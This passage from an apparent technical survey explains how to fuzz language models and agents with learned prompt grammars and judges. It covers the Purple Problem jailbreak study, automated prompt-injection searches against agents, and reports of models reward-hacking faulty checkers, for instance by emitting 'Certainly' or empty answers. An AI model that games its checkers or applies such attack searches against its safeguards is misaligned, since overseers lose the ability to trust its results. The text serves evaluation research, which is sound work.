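Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Study of Optimizing Rugged Landscapes with the cGA*, examined a harder case in which every string has a permanent random error, so rescoring it gives the same wrong score. The compact genetic algorithm still found strings made almost entirely of ones. It almost never generated the same string twice, so the errors of different strings that shared a bit tended to cancel out. Methods that changed one string at a time stopped at strings with little more than half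 ones, because they kept strings with unusually favourable errors.

Each rule appears in many prompts and relearning averages over them, so a judge that always makes the same mistake about a particular reply is tolerable if its mistakes are unrelated to the grammar's rules. Storing individual prompts instead removes the protection that this averaging provides.

### When errors depend on the rule

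The averaging fails if one rule attracts more false alarms than another. Suppose a grammar uses rule *i* in a share *p*ᵢ of its prompts, and the judge flags a share *q*ᵢ of the replies to those prompts. Out of *N* prompts, about *Np*ᵢ*q*ᵢ are judge-positives that used rule *i*. If the fuzzer relearns from all the judge-positives without mutation, the new share is

new *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / (*p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + …)

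The denominator is the same for every rule, so each rule's share grows in proportion to its judge-positive rate. Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011) proved a general version of this in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*. In an infinitely large population, the type with the highest average score eventually takes over completely, however much its individual scores vary.

A rule's true success rate *s*ᵢ matters only through its effect on *q*ᵢ:

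*q*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ*t* + (1 − *s*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ

where *t* is the judge's true-positive rate and *f*ᵢ is its false-positive rate on replies to prompts with that rule. If *f*ᵢ is the same for every rule, the rule that works best also has the highest judge-positive rate. Take two rules that start with equal shares and succeed 2% and 1% of the time. With a perfect judge, the better rule passes 95% of the prompts in five generations. With GPTFuzzer's judge and the same false-positive rate for both rules, it takes 14.

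Now suppose the false-positive rates differ. The judge catches 94% of unsafe replies. Rule A succeeds 10% of the time, and the judge flags 2% of its harmless replies. Rule B succeeds only 1% of the time, but it produces replies in a style that the judge often mistakes for compliance, so the judge flags 20% of the harmless ones. The judge-positive rates are

*q*_A = 0.10 × 0.94 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 11.2%

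*q*_B = 0.01 × 0.94 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 20.7%

Each generation multiplies the ratio of B's share to A's by 20.7/11.2, or about 1.85:

| Generation | Share of prompts with rule B | Success rate according to the judge | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 16.0% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 65% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 77% | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 86% | 19.4% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 92% | 20.0% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 96% | 20.3% | 1.4% |

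A tester who sees only the judge's figures would think the search was making steady progress, although it has lost three-quarters of its real successes.

Validating the judge at the start would not have predicted the later error rate either. The judge's behaviour on each rule never changes, but its overall false-positive rate rises from 11% in the first batch to 19% after five generations because the search moves toward replies that the judge gets wrong.

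A smaller gap between false-positive rates could have the same effect. A rule that never works would still displace rule A if the judge flagged more than 11.2% of its replies as successes. If rule A worked only 1% of the time, that threshold would fall to 2.9%. Small systematic errors therefore matter most when successes are rare.

Missed successes can also distort the search. Suppose rule C draws unsafe replies 30% of the time, but its replies are written as fiction and the judge catches only a tenth of the unsafe ones. With a false-positive rate of 2%, the judge marks 4.4% of all its replies as successes. When rule C competes with rule A, its share of the prompts falls from half to less than 1% in five generations, and the more serious weakness drops out of the search.

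Goschin and colleagues showed that selecting only the top-ranked part of a population doesn't necessarily favour the type with the highest average score. For example, a fifth of the prompts from one rule might always work and the rest never work, while every prompt from another rule works 30% of the time. The second rule has the higher average, but with five replies per prompt, 20% of the first rule's prompts get a perfect score, compared with 0.2% of the second's. Selecting the top tenth of prompts would therefore favour the first rule, which helps a tester who wants reliable prompts but misleads one who wants to know which rule causes the most failures.

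### Training against a faulty checker

Closely related experiments use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a method for training language models. A checker scores the model's answers to questions, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The checker has the same role as the judge in a prompt search, and its mistakes can spread in the same way.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this training with an equation much like the one for rule shares. It assumes that the chance of a scoring error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Whether the model improves then depends on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, known as *Youden's index*. If the index is positive, the model improves, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, which experiments on programming tasks confirmed. If it is negative,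 the model gets worse.

In the example with rules A and B, the judge starts with an index of 0.83, yet true success falls in every generation. We can't predict this from the index because the judge's errors depend on the rule as well as on whether the reply is unsafe.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums with several decimal numbers, for which a program can compute the right answer, and deliberately introduced mistakes into the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result.

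In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), models trained with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly" learned to begin with it. Their accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word was "python", the models learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented result, and their final accuracy was 0.6%.

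The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Training could collapse completely even when false positives were very rare at first. One error pattern caused a collapse, while a similar pattern with more errors only stopped further progress. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger brought and how often the model already used it. In the grammar, these correspond to a rule's judge-positive rate compared with the average and the rule's current share.

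Systematic false negatives caused only a delay in these experiments, because the models could switch to a format that the checker accepted and still solve the sums. That result doesn't carry over to red-teaming, because a search that avoids fiction when the judge misses unsafe replies written as fiction no longer tests for a real weakness.

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Models sometimes tolerated high rates of random error. In one study, Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of the training questions, and 75.9% when the checker made no errors. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when the checker reversed 30%, even though Youden's index was still 0.4, so a positive index does not guarantee successful training in practice.

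Models have also learned to exploit scoring errors that researchers did not plant. One language-model judge approved answers that contained only a phrase introducing reasoning, and after a model was trained against it, 94% of that model's outputs were "Thought Process:". With another judge, training collapsed in five of ten runs on mathematics problems, mostly because the model had learned to return empty answers. In a study with incomplete software tests, the training reward rose by 8.4 points while accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

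A checker's error rate can also rise as the model it checks improves. One checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Gupta and Joshi therefore warn that tests on a fixed set of answers may underestimate the problem, though they found no direct measurement of this during training.

A search over a prompt grammar has less freedom than these models. It leaves the target model unchanged and can only combine the alternatives in its grammar, so it can only fool the judge in ways those combinations allow. It can still concentrate on any scoring mistake that they trigger. A search that uses a language model to write new prompts has fewer limits and is more like the training experiments.

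### Testing the remedies

The example with rules A and B can show which common remedies deal with systematic error. The table gives the expected results after five generations, assuming that all prompts with the same rule have the same success and error rates and that errors on separate replies are independent.

| Method | Share of prompts with rule B | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relearn from the share of flagged replies | 96% | 1.4% |
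| Treat a prompt as a success if any of five replies is flagged | 89% | 1.9% |
| Require at least three flagged replies out of five | over 99.9% | 1.0% |
| Keep 80% of the old probabilities each time | 64% | 4.2% |
| Choose the rule at random for 10% of prompts | 87% | 2.2% |
| Require a second judge with unrelated errors to agree | under 0.1% | 10.0% |
| Require a second judge that repeats half of the false alarms | 63% | 4.4% |
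| Correct each rule's score with human labels | under 0.1% | 10.0% |

Finite scores mainly help with random error. With a false-positive rate of 2.7%, a prompt that never works has a 13% chance of at least one flagged reply in five, but its finite score would then usually be one out of five. However, rule B gets more flagged replies than rule A on average, so a finite score can't rank them correctly.

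A stricter threshold makes this example worse because it removes isolated false alarms but favors a rule that causes them repeatedly. Only 1.2% of rule A's prompts get at least three flagged replies, compared with 6.4% of rule B's. Rule B's advantage per generation rises from a factor of 1.85 to 5.4, so its share of the prompts passes 96% after two generations instead of five.

Smoothing here means mixing the new probabilities with the old ones. It reduces the influence of any single batch, which protects against random error and slows genetic drift. In the example, it delays rule B's takeover from five generations to about 30, but the delay helps only if the tester uses it to look for mistakes. Adding 1 to every count, as in the umbrella example, has a similar effect when the counts are small.

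If mutation picks the rule at random for a tenth of the prompts, rule B's share levels off at about 90%. Rule A never disappears, so the search can recover quickly if the tester replaces the judge. But mutation can't make the search recover while the judge still rates B higher.

Running the same judge again helps only if its verdict on the same reply varies. If each harmless reply from rule B has a 20% chance of a false alarm every time the judge scores it, a majority vote of five verdicts reduces the rate to 6%. If the judge always flags the same fifth of those replies, the rate stays at 20% however many times it runs. Sampling more replies from the target model makes the estimate of rule B's 20.7% judge-positive rate more precise, which makes the search more likely to choose the wrong rule.

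Suppose a second judge also catches 94% of unsafe replies, flags 2% of harmless ones from either rule, and makes mistakes unrelated to the first judge's. Counting a reply as a success only when both judges flag it reduces rule B's judge-positive rate to 1.3%, compared with 8.9% for rule A. But the pair misses 12% of real successes instead of 6%.

But if the second judge repeats more than about 44% of the first judge's false alarms, rule B still takes over. That much overlap is plausible. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, nine leading judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

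Human checks between generations are the most direct remedy, and they can take little effort if the tester groups them by rule. In the example, 84% of rule A's judge-positives are real, compared with 4.5% of rule B's. If people check 20 from each rule, they should find about 17 real successes for A and one for B. Multiplying each rule's judge-positive rate by its share of real successes gives scores of 9.4% and 0.94%, which restores the correct order. Twenty labels per rule give only a rough estimate, but they are more than enough to detect a difference this large.

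Each prompt contains one alternative from every slot, so a larger grammar doesn't need 20 new labels for every alternative. With ten slots of ten equally likely alternatives, 200 labelled judge-positives would include each alternative about 20 times, if the judge flags them all about equally often. The saved derivations make it easy to calculate each alternative's share of real successes. The labels are most useful in the first few generations, before the search has discarded the better rules.

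People would need to check some of the replies that the judge called safe, as well as those it flagged, because the judge misses most of rule C's successes. About 28% of the rule C replies that the judge called safe are unsafe, so a sample of 20 should contain five or six unsafe replies. If only 1% of a rule's unflagged replies were unsafe, people would have to read about 100 to find one.

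## Targets whose failures can be checked exactly

A short program can detect some failures without interpreting the target model's reply, so these failures need neither a judge nor a human reader. The check for the word "umbrella" is an example. With an exact check, every recorded success is real, even when only one reply in 1,000 is a failure. Relearning then favours the rules that work most often, so rule B in the earlier example would shrink from half of the prompts to about 1% in two generations.

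### Astraea and its pairs of sentences

Soremekun, Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2020) built Astraea, a fuzzer that tests language software for unfair treatment of people and learns its grammar's probabilities from an exact check. The grammar produces two sentences that differ in one word or phrase, such as "The CEO feels enraged" and "The cleaner feels enraged", and Astraea runs the software on both. A sentiment analyser, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, should give both the same label, so Astraea can detect a failure by comparing the two labels. In early 2021, Google's service scored the CEO's sentence at −0.7 and the cleaner's at +0.6, so it labelled the cleaner's sentence positive.

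Astraea works in two phases. In the random phase, all the alternatives of a rule are equally likely, and Astraea counts how many tests used each word and how many of those revealed a difference. In the directed phase, it sets the probabilities from these counts:

*e*ᵢ = (violations in tests with word *i*) / (tests with word *i*)

*p*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ / (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + …)

EvoGFuzz counts only how often the selected inputs used a rule, so a rule that is already common has an advantage. Astraea removes that advantage by dividing by the number of tests. Suppose two words start out equally likely and cause violations in 30% and 10% of their tests. Relearning from the violations alone would give the first word 75% of the tests, then 90%, then 96%. Astraea's formula would also give it 75%, but repeating the calculation would not change that share, so the second word would keep the other 25%.

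Soremekun and colleagues published a longer journal version in 2022. It covers 18 systems that perform three kinds of language task, with 573,200 tests and 102,536 violations in total:

| | Random phase | Directed phase |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 301,069 | 272,131 |
| Violations | 40,308 | 62,228 |
| Violations per test, all tests pooled | 13.4% | 22.9% |
| Violations per test, average of 16 test configurations | 18% | 28% |
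| Share of the grammar's words and phrases used | 98.9% | 89.7% |

The published 1.6-fold gain comes from the averages in the fourth row, while the pooled rates give a 1.7-fold gain. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since the violation rate had a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point over ten repeats of one set of tests. However, the directed phase explored about 20% fewer combinations of the words under test.

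The total number of violations is less meaningful than the gain. Six of the 16 configurations used the same kind of test, in which a model fills in a blank with "his" or "her", and differed only in how large a gap between two sentences counted as unfair. Raising this threshold from 5 to 30 percentage points reduced the share of tests that were violations from 56% to 12%. The six configurations produced 38% of all violations, so the total depends partly on how many thresholds the researchers included.

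The learned probabilities were also easy to interpret. In NeuralCoref, a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, 98% of tests with the word "CEO" revealed a difference, because the program linked "he" but not "she" to the CEO. When Soremekun and colleagues added sentences with the worst words to a sentiment model's training data, violations fell by 76% on average, while accuracy fell from 87% to 85.6%. Violations also fell by about half when they put the same words into sentences from another dataset, which is good evidence that the grammar had exposed a weakness in the model and not just a quirk of its own sentences.

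### What a difference between two outputs can establish

If the software always gives the same output for the same input, a difference shows that changing the word changed the result, but not which output is wrong. Matching outputs don't show that either is correct, since a system that labelled both enraged people as happy would pass.

For some grammars, Astraea can check exactly whether a model's output is wrong. For example, when its generator puts the word "enraged" into a sentence, a simple program can work out that the correct sentiment label is negative. A tester can make a prompt grammar's outputs checkable in the same way by building questions from parts with known answers.

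Whether a difference between two probabilities is unfair can depend on policy. For the blank in a sentence about a doctor travelling to "___ hometown", the language model BERT gave "his" a probability of 70% and "her" 18%. One policy might require equal probabilities, while another might require them to match the US workforce, where about 44% of doctors are women. BERT fails both, but a model that gave "his" 55% would fail only the first. People have to choose the policy, and a program can then apply it exactly.

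Some of the measured unfairness may come from ordinary instability, where almost any change of wording can alter the label, rather than from prejudice. The sentiment systems treated 18% of pairs differently when the sentences were neutral, such as one about seeing Tia or Mark in the market, but only 9% to 11% of pairs that tested gender or race.

Chat models add another difficulty because their replies vary. Suppose a model labels each of two sentences correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. Its two labels will differ in 9.5% of tests (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), even though it treats both sentences alike. A tester therefore also needs to run pairs of identical sentences to measure this background rate, and count only the differences beyond it.

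Astraea's predecessor, OGMA, gives two systems the same input and compares their outputs. Udeshi and Chattopadhyay (2019), in *Grammar Based Directed Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, ran sentences through pairs of commercial text classifiers, which assign topics such as sport or science. They measured agreement by dividing the number of topics both classifiers chose by the number that at least one chose. If one returns sport and health and the other returns health and travel, the agreement is 1/3. OGMA reports an error when agreement falls below a threshold the tester sets.

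Once OGMA finds an error, it replaces one word in the derivation tree, for example "dog" with "cat". If the classifiers still disagree, it continues from the new sentence. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous sentence and changes a different word. OGMA found up to 489% more errors than random generation from the same grammar. The search works because errors tend to cluster among similar sentences.

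A large disagreement between two classifiers usually means at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. It also misses every mistake they share. A red-teamer who compared two chat models and treated any difference as a failure would have the same problems. If one model refuses a request and the other answers it, the answer may be unsafe or the refusal may be unnecessary.

### The Purple Problem

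A defence against jailbreaks can fail because it has the wrong definition of unsafe output, or because it can't enforce the definition it has. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separates these causes by using a definition that needs no interpretation. A response is unsafe if it contains "purple" or "Purple", and safe otherwise.

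The researchers collected 3,552 questions that invite the word and tested three models with about 7 billion parameters. Before any safety training, the models avoided the word on 11% to 15% of the test questions. After one common kind of fine-tuning, they avoided it every time. But when the researchers used GCG to add optimised strings of characters to the questions, the fine-tuned models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

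Kim and colleagues then added more defences to the fine-tuned models. The table gives the share of responses without the word, as a range over the three models:

| Added defence | Attack strings made without knowledge of the defence | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of attack strings | 100% | 0–9% |
| Paraphrasing each prompt | 99.6–100% | 10–38% |
| Showing the model examples of refusals | 0–100% | 0–7% |
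| Rejecting prompts with improbable text | 100% | 0–24% |

If a model had judged success, false positives could have caused part of the drop in the last column. Every failure here contains the forbidden word, so the defences did fail. The results also show that a fixed set of attacks is a poor test, because three of the four defences looked almost perfect until the attacks changed.

The defence that did hold was a program that blocks any response containing the word. Developers can often add such a filter when an exact check exists, so the failures that are easiest to verify are also among the easiest to prevent. For a red-teamer, a forbidden word is most useful for testing the search itself, because if a learned grammar elicits the word no more often than random generation does, judge errors can't be the reason.

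Filtering works much less well with an imperfect definition. When Kim and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier to filter answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions, it rejected 64.3% of them. It wrongly flagged far fewer of HarmBench's own validation responses, so a classifier can become much less accurate on an unfamiliar kind of text, while a check for one word remains exact.

An exact check can still miss what a response means. Asked what colour red and blue make, one fine-tuned model answered that the result is a colour "intermediate between the two". This response passes, although it gives most of the answer. "PURPLE" in capitals would also pass, because the definition of failure doesn't cover it.

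### Agents and the evidence they leave

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and uses tools, such as an email account or a file system. Many agent failures leave evidence that another program can check. A tester can plant a secret in a file and search outgoing messages for it, look for a forbidden call in the log of tool calls, or compare a file before and after the test.

Most of these tests involve *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used set of tests, provides simulated accounts for work, banking, travel and messaging. Each test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal. Separate programs then inspect the accounts to check whether the agent completed the task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

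In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran automated searches on 80 of these combinations. In the more successful method, GPT-5 wrote the injections and GPT-5 mini, acting as the judge, rated each response from 1 to 10 by how willing the agent seemed to pursue the attacker's goal. The search built on the highest-rated injections. AgentDojo's exact check then determined which injections had worked.

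They used a judge for guidance because a yes-or-no check can't reward partial progress. *AgentVigil* (2025), an earlier fuzzer for agents, added an intermediate score for the same reason. In the study by Hofer and colleagues, having both measures made it possible to test the judge against the recorded outcome:

| | Agent based on Qwen3 4B | Agent based on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real successes the judge found | 100% | 100% |
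| Precision | 52.3% | 29.4% |
| Accuracy | 53.1% | 85.9% |
| False-positive rate implied by these figures | about 97% | about 15% |

On the Qwen agent, the judge marked almost every attack as a success. It was more accurate on GPT-5, mainly because most attacks failed and it labelled most of those failures correctly, but its success verdicts were wrong even more often than on Qwen. Some of these errors arose because the judge read only the agent's first response and rated its apparent intent, whereas the exact check examined the final result. If an agent agreed to send an email but used the wrong address, the judge could count a success and the check a failure.

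The exact check prevented these errors from inflating the reported success rates, but the judge still chose which injections the search developed. Hofer and colleagues think a better-calibrated judge could make the search substantially more effective. A tester who uses a judge to measure partial progress should therefore relearn from exact successes once there are enough of them.

### Evolving a search against exact checks

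A fuzzer can also use an agent's tool calls as feedback in place of code coverage. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can run the same code to read a file as to overwrite it, although the effects are completely different. Their fuzzer records the order in which the agent calls its tools. It saves any injection that achieves the attacker's goal. If an unsuccessful injection produces a new sequence of calls, the fuzzer keeps it to modify further.

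Zhang and colleagues report that VeriGrey was 33% more effective than a fuzzer without tool-sequence feedback on AgentDojo, using an agent based on the 2025 model GPT-4.1. VeriGrey did clearly worse when they turned this feedback off, so the tool sequences contributed to the gain. In tests on OpenClaw, a personal assistant, VeriGrey found working variants of all ten malicious add-ons when the assistant ran on Kimi K2.5, and of nine when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

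Tool sequences take almost no computation to record and are more closely related to harm than neuron coverage is. However, an agent may call its tools in a new order by chance. Rerunning a promising input, as AFL does when an input seems to reach new code, would show whether the new sequence is stable.

A search in Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenART Arena*, comes closer to relearning a grammar. It evolves the files, tools, instructions and memory that an agent encounters, while the user's task and the exact check stay the same. Some changes become available only after others, much as a grammar rule applies only once its symbol has appeared. Each available change has a learned value *Q*, and the search chooses among them with probability

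*p*ᵢ = exp(*Q*ᵢ/τ) / (exp(*Q*₁/τ) + exp(*Q*₂/τ) + …)

The constant τ controls how strongly the search favours changes with high values. When τ is 0.2, two changes with values of 0.6 and 0.2 have probabilities of 88% and 12%. The search raises the values of the changes used in a round only if the result beats the best score so far, and it divides the improvement among them. Repeating a known failure therefore earns no credit, whereas in FDLoop it still earns a little.

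The tests covered 15 agents with five models each, for 75 combinations. The overall attack success rate was 85.0%. The search aims for the best result over a set number of rounds, so this is probably the share of scenarios broken within that limit, not the share of single attempts that succeeded. The search's lead over one that evolved only instructions grew from 1.8–2.7% in the simplest scenarios to 17.2–17.6% in the most complex. That comparison supports evolving the whole environment but doesn't isolate the benefit of the learned values.

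Exact checks can contain bugs too. Before accepting a scenario, Chen and colleagues tested its check on one known safe outcome and one known unsafe outcome. A human audit of a sample of checks then found 99.3% of them correct. At that rate, about 70 of 10,000 scenarios would still have a faulty check. A faulty check makes the same mistake every time, so a search can learn to exploit it as it would exploit a judge's systematic errors.

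### Where exact checks fall short

The kind of evidence a program inspects matters as much as its reliability. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) evolves the written skills of an attacking agent, and in 400 of its test cases a program decides success by searching for a particular piece of text. Such a search is exact, but text can mention an action that never took place. Inspecting the account or file afterwards is safer. The common checks have different gaps:

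| Check | Harm it can miss | How it could succeed by accident |
|---|---|---|
| A planted secret appears in a message | The agent encodes or paraphrases the secret | The secret is short or easy to guess |
| The log contains a forbidden tool call | The agent gets the same result with another tool | The user's own task needs that call |
| A file has changed | The agent reads or copies the file | The user's task or another program changes it |

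A tester can make some accidental successes very unlikely by using a longer random secret. A message that lists 50 random four-digit numbers will contain a secret four-digit code about once in 200 times. A random string of 16 letters and digits would practically never appear by chance. Running the user's task without an attack can reveal accidental successes of the other two kinds.

A strict check can also miss attacks that nearly achieve their goal. *Render Before Reading* (2026) used AgentDojo's strict check, which counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's exact goal with the right details. An agent that transferred money to the wrong account would be counted as safe. The study therefore added a relaxed check for actions such as retrieving a password or transferring money, but describes this check as "not a formal bound on real-world harm".

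Attacks can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's resistance. In the same study, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default instructions. In the logs, the agent often put off financial actions because the tasks lacked details. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to act, which removed one of those reasons.

A target model's behavior can vary between runs even when its failures can be checked exactly. Hofer and colleagues ran each injection six times and repeated each search four times. Injections designed to work across many tasks succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts on GPT-5, but they succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations. None of those injections worked on the travel tasks, which the search had not used, so a search guided by real successes can still produce an attack that works only on the kinds of tasks used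 in the search.

Much harmful text contains nothing a program can check to confirm that it is harmful. Whether medical advice is dangerous or an article is misleading depends on what the words mean and how someone could use them. A tester can always write a simple rule, but it may measure the wrong thing, as a search for refusal phrases often does.

A grammar learned with an exact check may not help with these harder targets. Rules that get an assistant to mention umbrellas may not work on a request it has learned to refuse, and only tests on such requests can show whether they do. The Purple Problem does give reason to doubt, though, that a defence that can't block one word could enforce a complicated policy.

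## Confirming and reporting what the search finds

A search ends with a learned grammar and a list of prompts that the judge scored highly. Those scores overstate how well the prompts work, because the search chose the prompts for their high scores and some of them were lucky. To get a result that others can trust, the tester has to collect new data:

1. Stop the search, and write down which prompts to test, what counts as success and how many attempts to allow.
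2. Send each prompt again, several times, and also combine it with requests that the search never used.
3. Score the new replies with a judge that played no part in the search.
4. Have people label a random sample of the replies this judge flagged and a random sample of those it didn't.
5. Use the labels to estimate the true success rate, with a margin of error.
6. Do the same for simple baselines that had the same budget.
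7. Group the confirmed successes into distinct findings.

### Fresh replies, fresh requests and another judge

If a prompt works half the time, estimating its success rate from 20 new replies gives a standard error of 11 percentage points, and using 100 replies reduces this to 5. If none of 100 replies is unsafe, the prompt may still work up to about 3% of the time.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) use a stricter rule in *The Great Pretender*, counting a prompt as successful only if ten verdicts in a row are "harmful". This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from inconsistent verdicts. The rule doesn't catch a judge that makes the same mistake ten times. It can also miss real weaknesses, since a prompt that works 90% of the time succeeds ten times in a row only 35%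 of the time. Reporting the share of new replies that are unsafe is more informative.

New requests matter because a template can work well on the requests used to select it and fail on others. Chouldechova and colleagues treat success on the selection requests and success on new requests as different measures, and they classify GPTFuzzer's success rate for its best single template as the first. The new requests also have to be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from one published set, all of which were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly have violated the policy for only one request. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

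Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the final judge separate from the one that guides the attack, and they disclose that their study used Qwen3 30B for both jobs in some attacks. However, a separate judge isn't necessarily independent. Chouldechova and colleagues tested a setup in which one model picked the best response and another decided whether it was a success. Both models had the same kind of training, on different data from the same source. Letting the second model do both jobs raised the success rate only modestly, so a closely related judge may add little protection. It is better to choose a judge from another developer and to save all replies so that other judges can score them later.

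People who label replies should not see the judge's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a judge to check recommended products against a catalogue, acknowledges that showing the verdict on its labelling form biased people towards agreeing with it.

### Correcting the success rate

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the test's *sensitivity*, which is another name for the true-positive rate, and its *specificity*, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. For a judge, the observed success rate is

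observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 94% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 12% of replies, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.84, or about 2.4%. False alarms account for almost 10 of the 12 percentage points.

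The result depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 92%, the true rate would be 4.7%, and if it were 88%, the true rate would be zero. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + π² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

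Here *p* is the observed rate over *n* replies, π is the corrected rate, *a* is the sensitivity and *b* is the specificity. People have labelled *m*₀ harmless replies and *m*₁ unsafe ones to measure the judge's error rates. With 10,000 replies and 100 labels of each kind, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 9%. Increasing the harmless labels to 1,000 narrows the range to between 0.1% and 4.7%. Lee and colleagues also derive the best way to divide the labels, which in this example is nine or ten harmless replies for every unsafe one.

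The correction can also fail outright:

- The denominator is Youden's index. If it is zero, the correction has no answer, because the verdicts then contain no information about the true rate, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains.
- If the observed rate is lower than the estimated false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. This happened to three of four results in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where the specificity rested on only three labels.
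- If the judge flags nothing, the correction can't produce a positive rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects.

Some researchers replace negative success rates with zero, but a tester should report them as too low to measure, because a reader could take zero to mean that the attack never works.

### Multiplying by precision

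*A Coin Flip for Safety* used a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the judge's precision. In the example above, precision is 18.7%, so the result is 12% × 18.7% = 2.2%. This leaves out the unsafe replies that the judge missed, which make up another 0.14 percentage points. The gap is small because this judge misses only 6% of unsafe replies, but with a sensitivity of 50% the result would be half the true rate. The study couldn't correct for missed cases because people labelled only the replies that a judge had flagged.

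Precision changes with the true rate, so a tester can't reuse a value measured in another experiment. Lee and colleagues showed in simulations that corrections based on reused precision become biased when the true rate changes. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate as long as sensitivity and specificity remain the same. But a prompt search changes those too, since it can move towards replies that the judge gets wrong.

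The labels therefore need to come from the confirmation run itself. The tester can then calculate the rate directly:

true rate = observed rate × (unsafe share of flagged replies) + (1 − observed rate) × (unsafe share of unflagged replies)

The first term of this formula is the correction by precision, and the second adds the missed cases. Suppose the judge flags 1,200 of 10,000 replies. People label 200 flagged replies and 200 unflagged ones, and find 37 unsafe replies in the first group and none in the second. The first term is 2.2%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The second could be as high as 1.3%, because up to about 1.5% of unflagged replies could be unsafe even though people found none in 200. The true rate is probably between 1.6% and 4.2%, a narrower range than the Rogan–Gladen correction gave with 1,100 labels.

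Having people label a random sample can be a better way to estimate a rate than using a judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to beat a random sample with the same number of human labels. By their formula, if the true rate were 2.4%, a judge would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 98% each to do better.

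Comparisons need separate labels for each side. If a tester corrects two observed rates with the same sensitivity and specificity, the difference between the corrected rates is

(observed rate A − observed rate B) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The shared correction makes the observed difference larger and never changes its direction, provided the judge is better than chance but imperfect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with two models that answered biology questions. The first was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind. A method that used separate labels for each model got the direction right but overestimated the lead at 14.9 points. Prompts from a learned grammar and from its starting version can also lead a judge to make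 different errors, so people should label replies to both.

### What ten positives show

At the 22% precision in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a single judge-positive is weak evidence that the model produced anything harmful. If ten positives are independent, the chance that at least one is real is

1 − 0.78¹⁰ = 92%

The study accordingly recommends collecting several positives for each request instead of stopping at the first.

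However, positives from the same grammar rule are not independent, because if the judge misclassifies a style once, it will probably do so again. Suppose 22% of rules produce positives that are real 84% of the time, and the other 78% produce positives that are real 4.5% of the time. Overall precision is still 22%. Ten positives from ten randomly chosen rules include at least one real case 92% of the time, but ten from a single randomly chosen rule do so only 51% of the time. If each rule's positives were all real or all false, the chance of finding a real case from a single rule would stay at 22% however many positives the tester collected.

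The margin of error also has to reflect this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a similar problem because pairs of review comments about the same paper were related. The study repeatedly drew a random sample of whole papers, with replacement, and recalculated the corrected rate each time. A red-teamer can do the same with whole groups of prompts that share a rule.

### Counting distinct findings

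Unsafe replies have no crash location to group them by, and counting prompts is a poor substitute. Doumbouya and colleagues reported 15,891 new attacks, 2,656 of which had estimated success rates of at least 40%. Each attack was a separate program, but many may have worked for the same reason. The search also tested each program on only five requests, so a 40% success rate could mean that the judge marked just two replies as successful.

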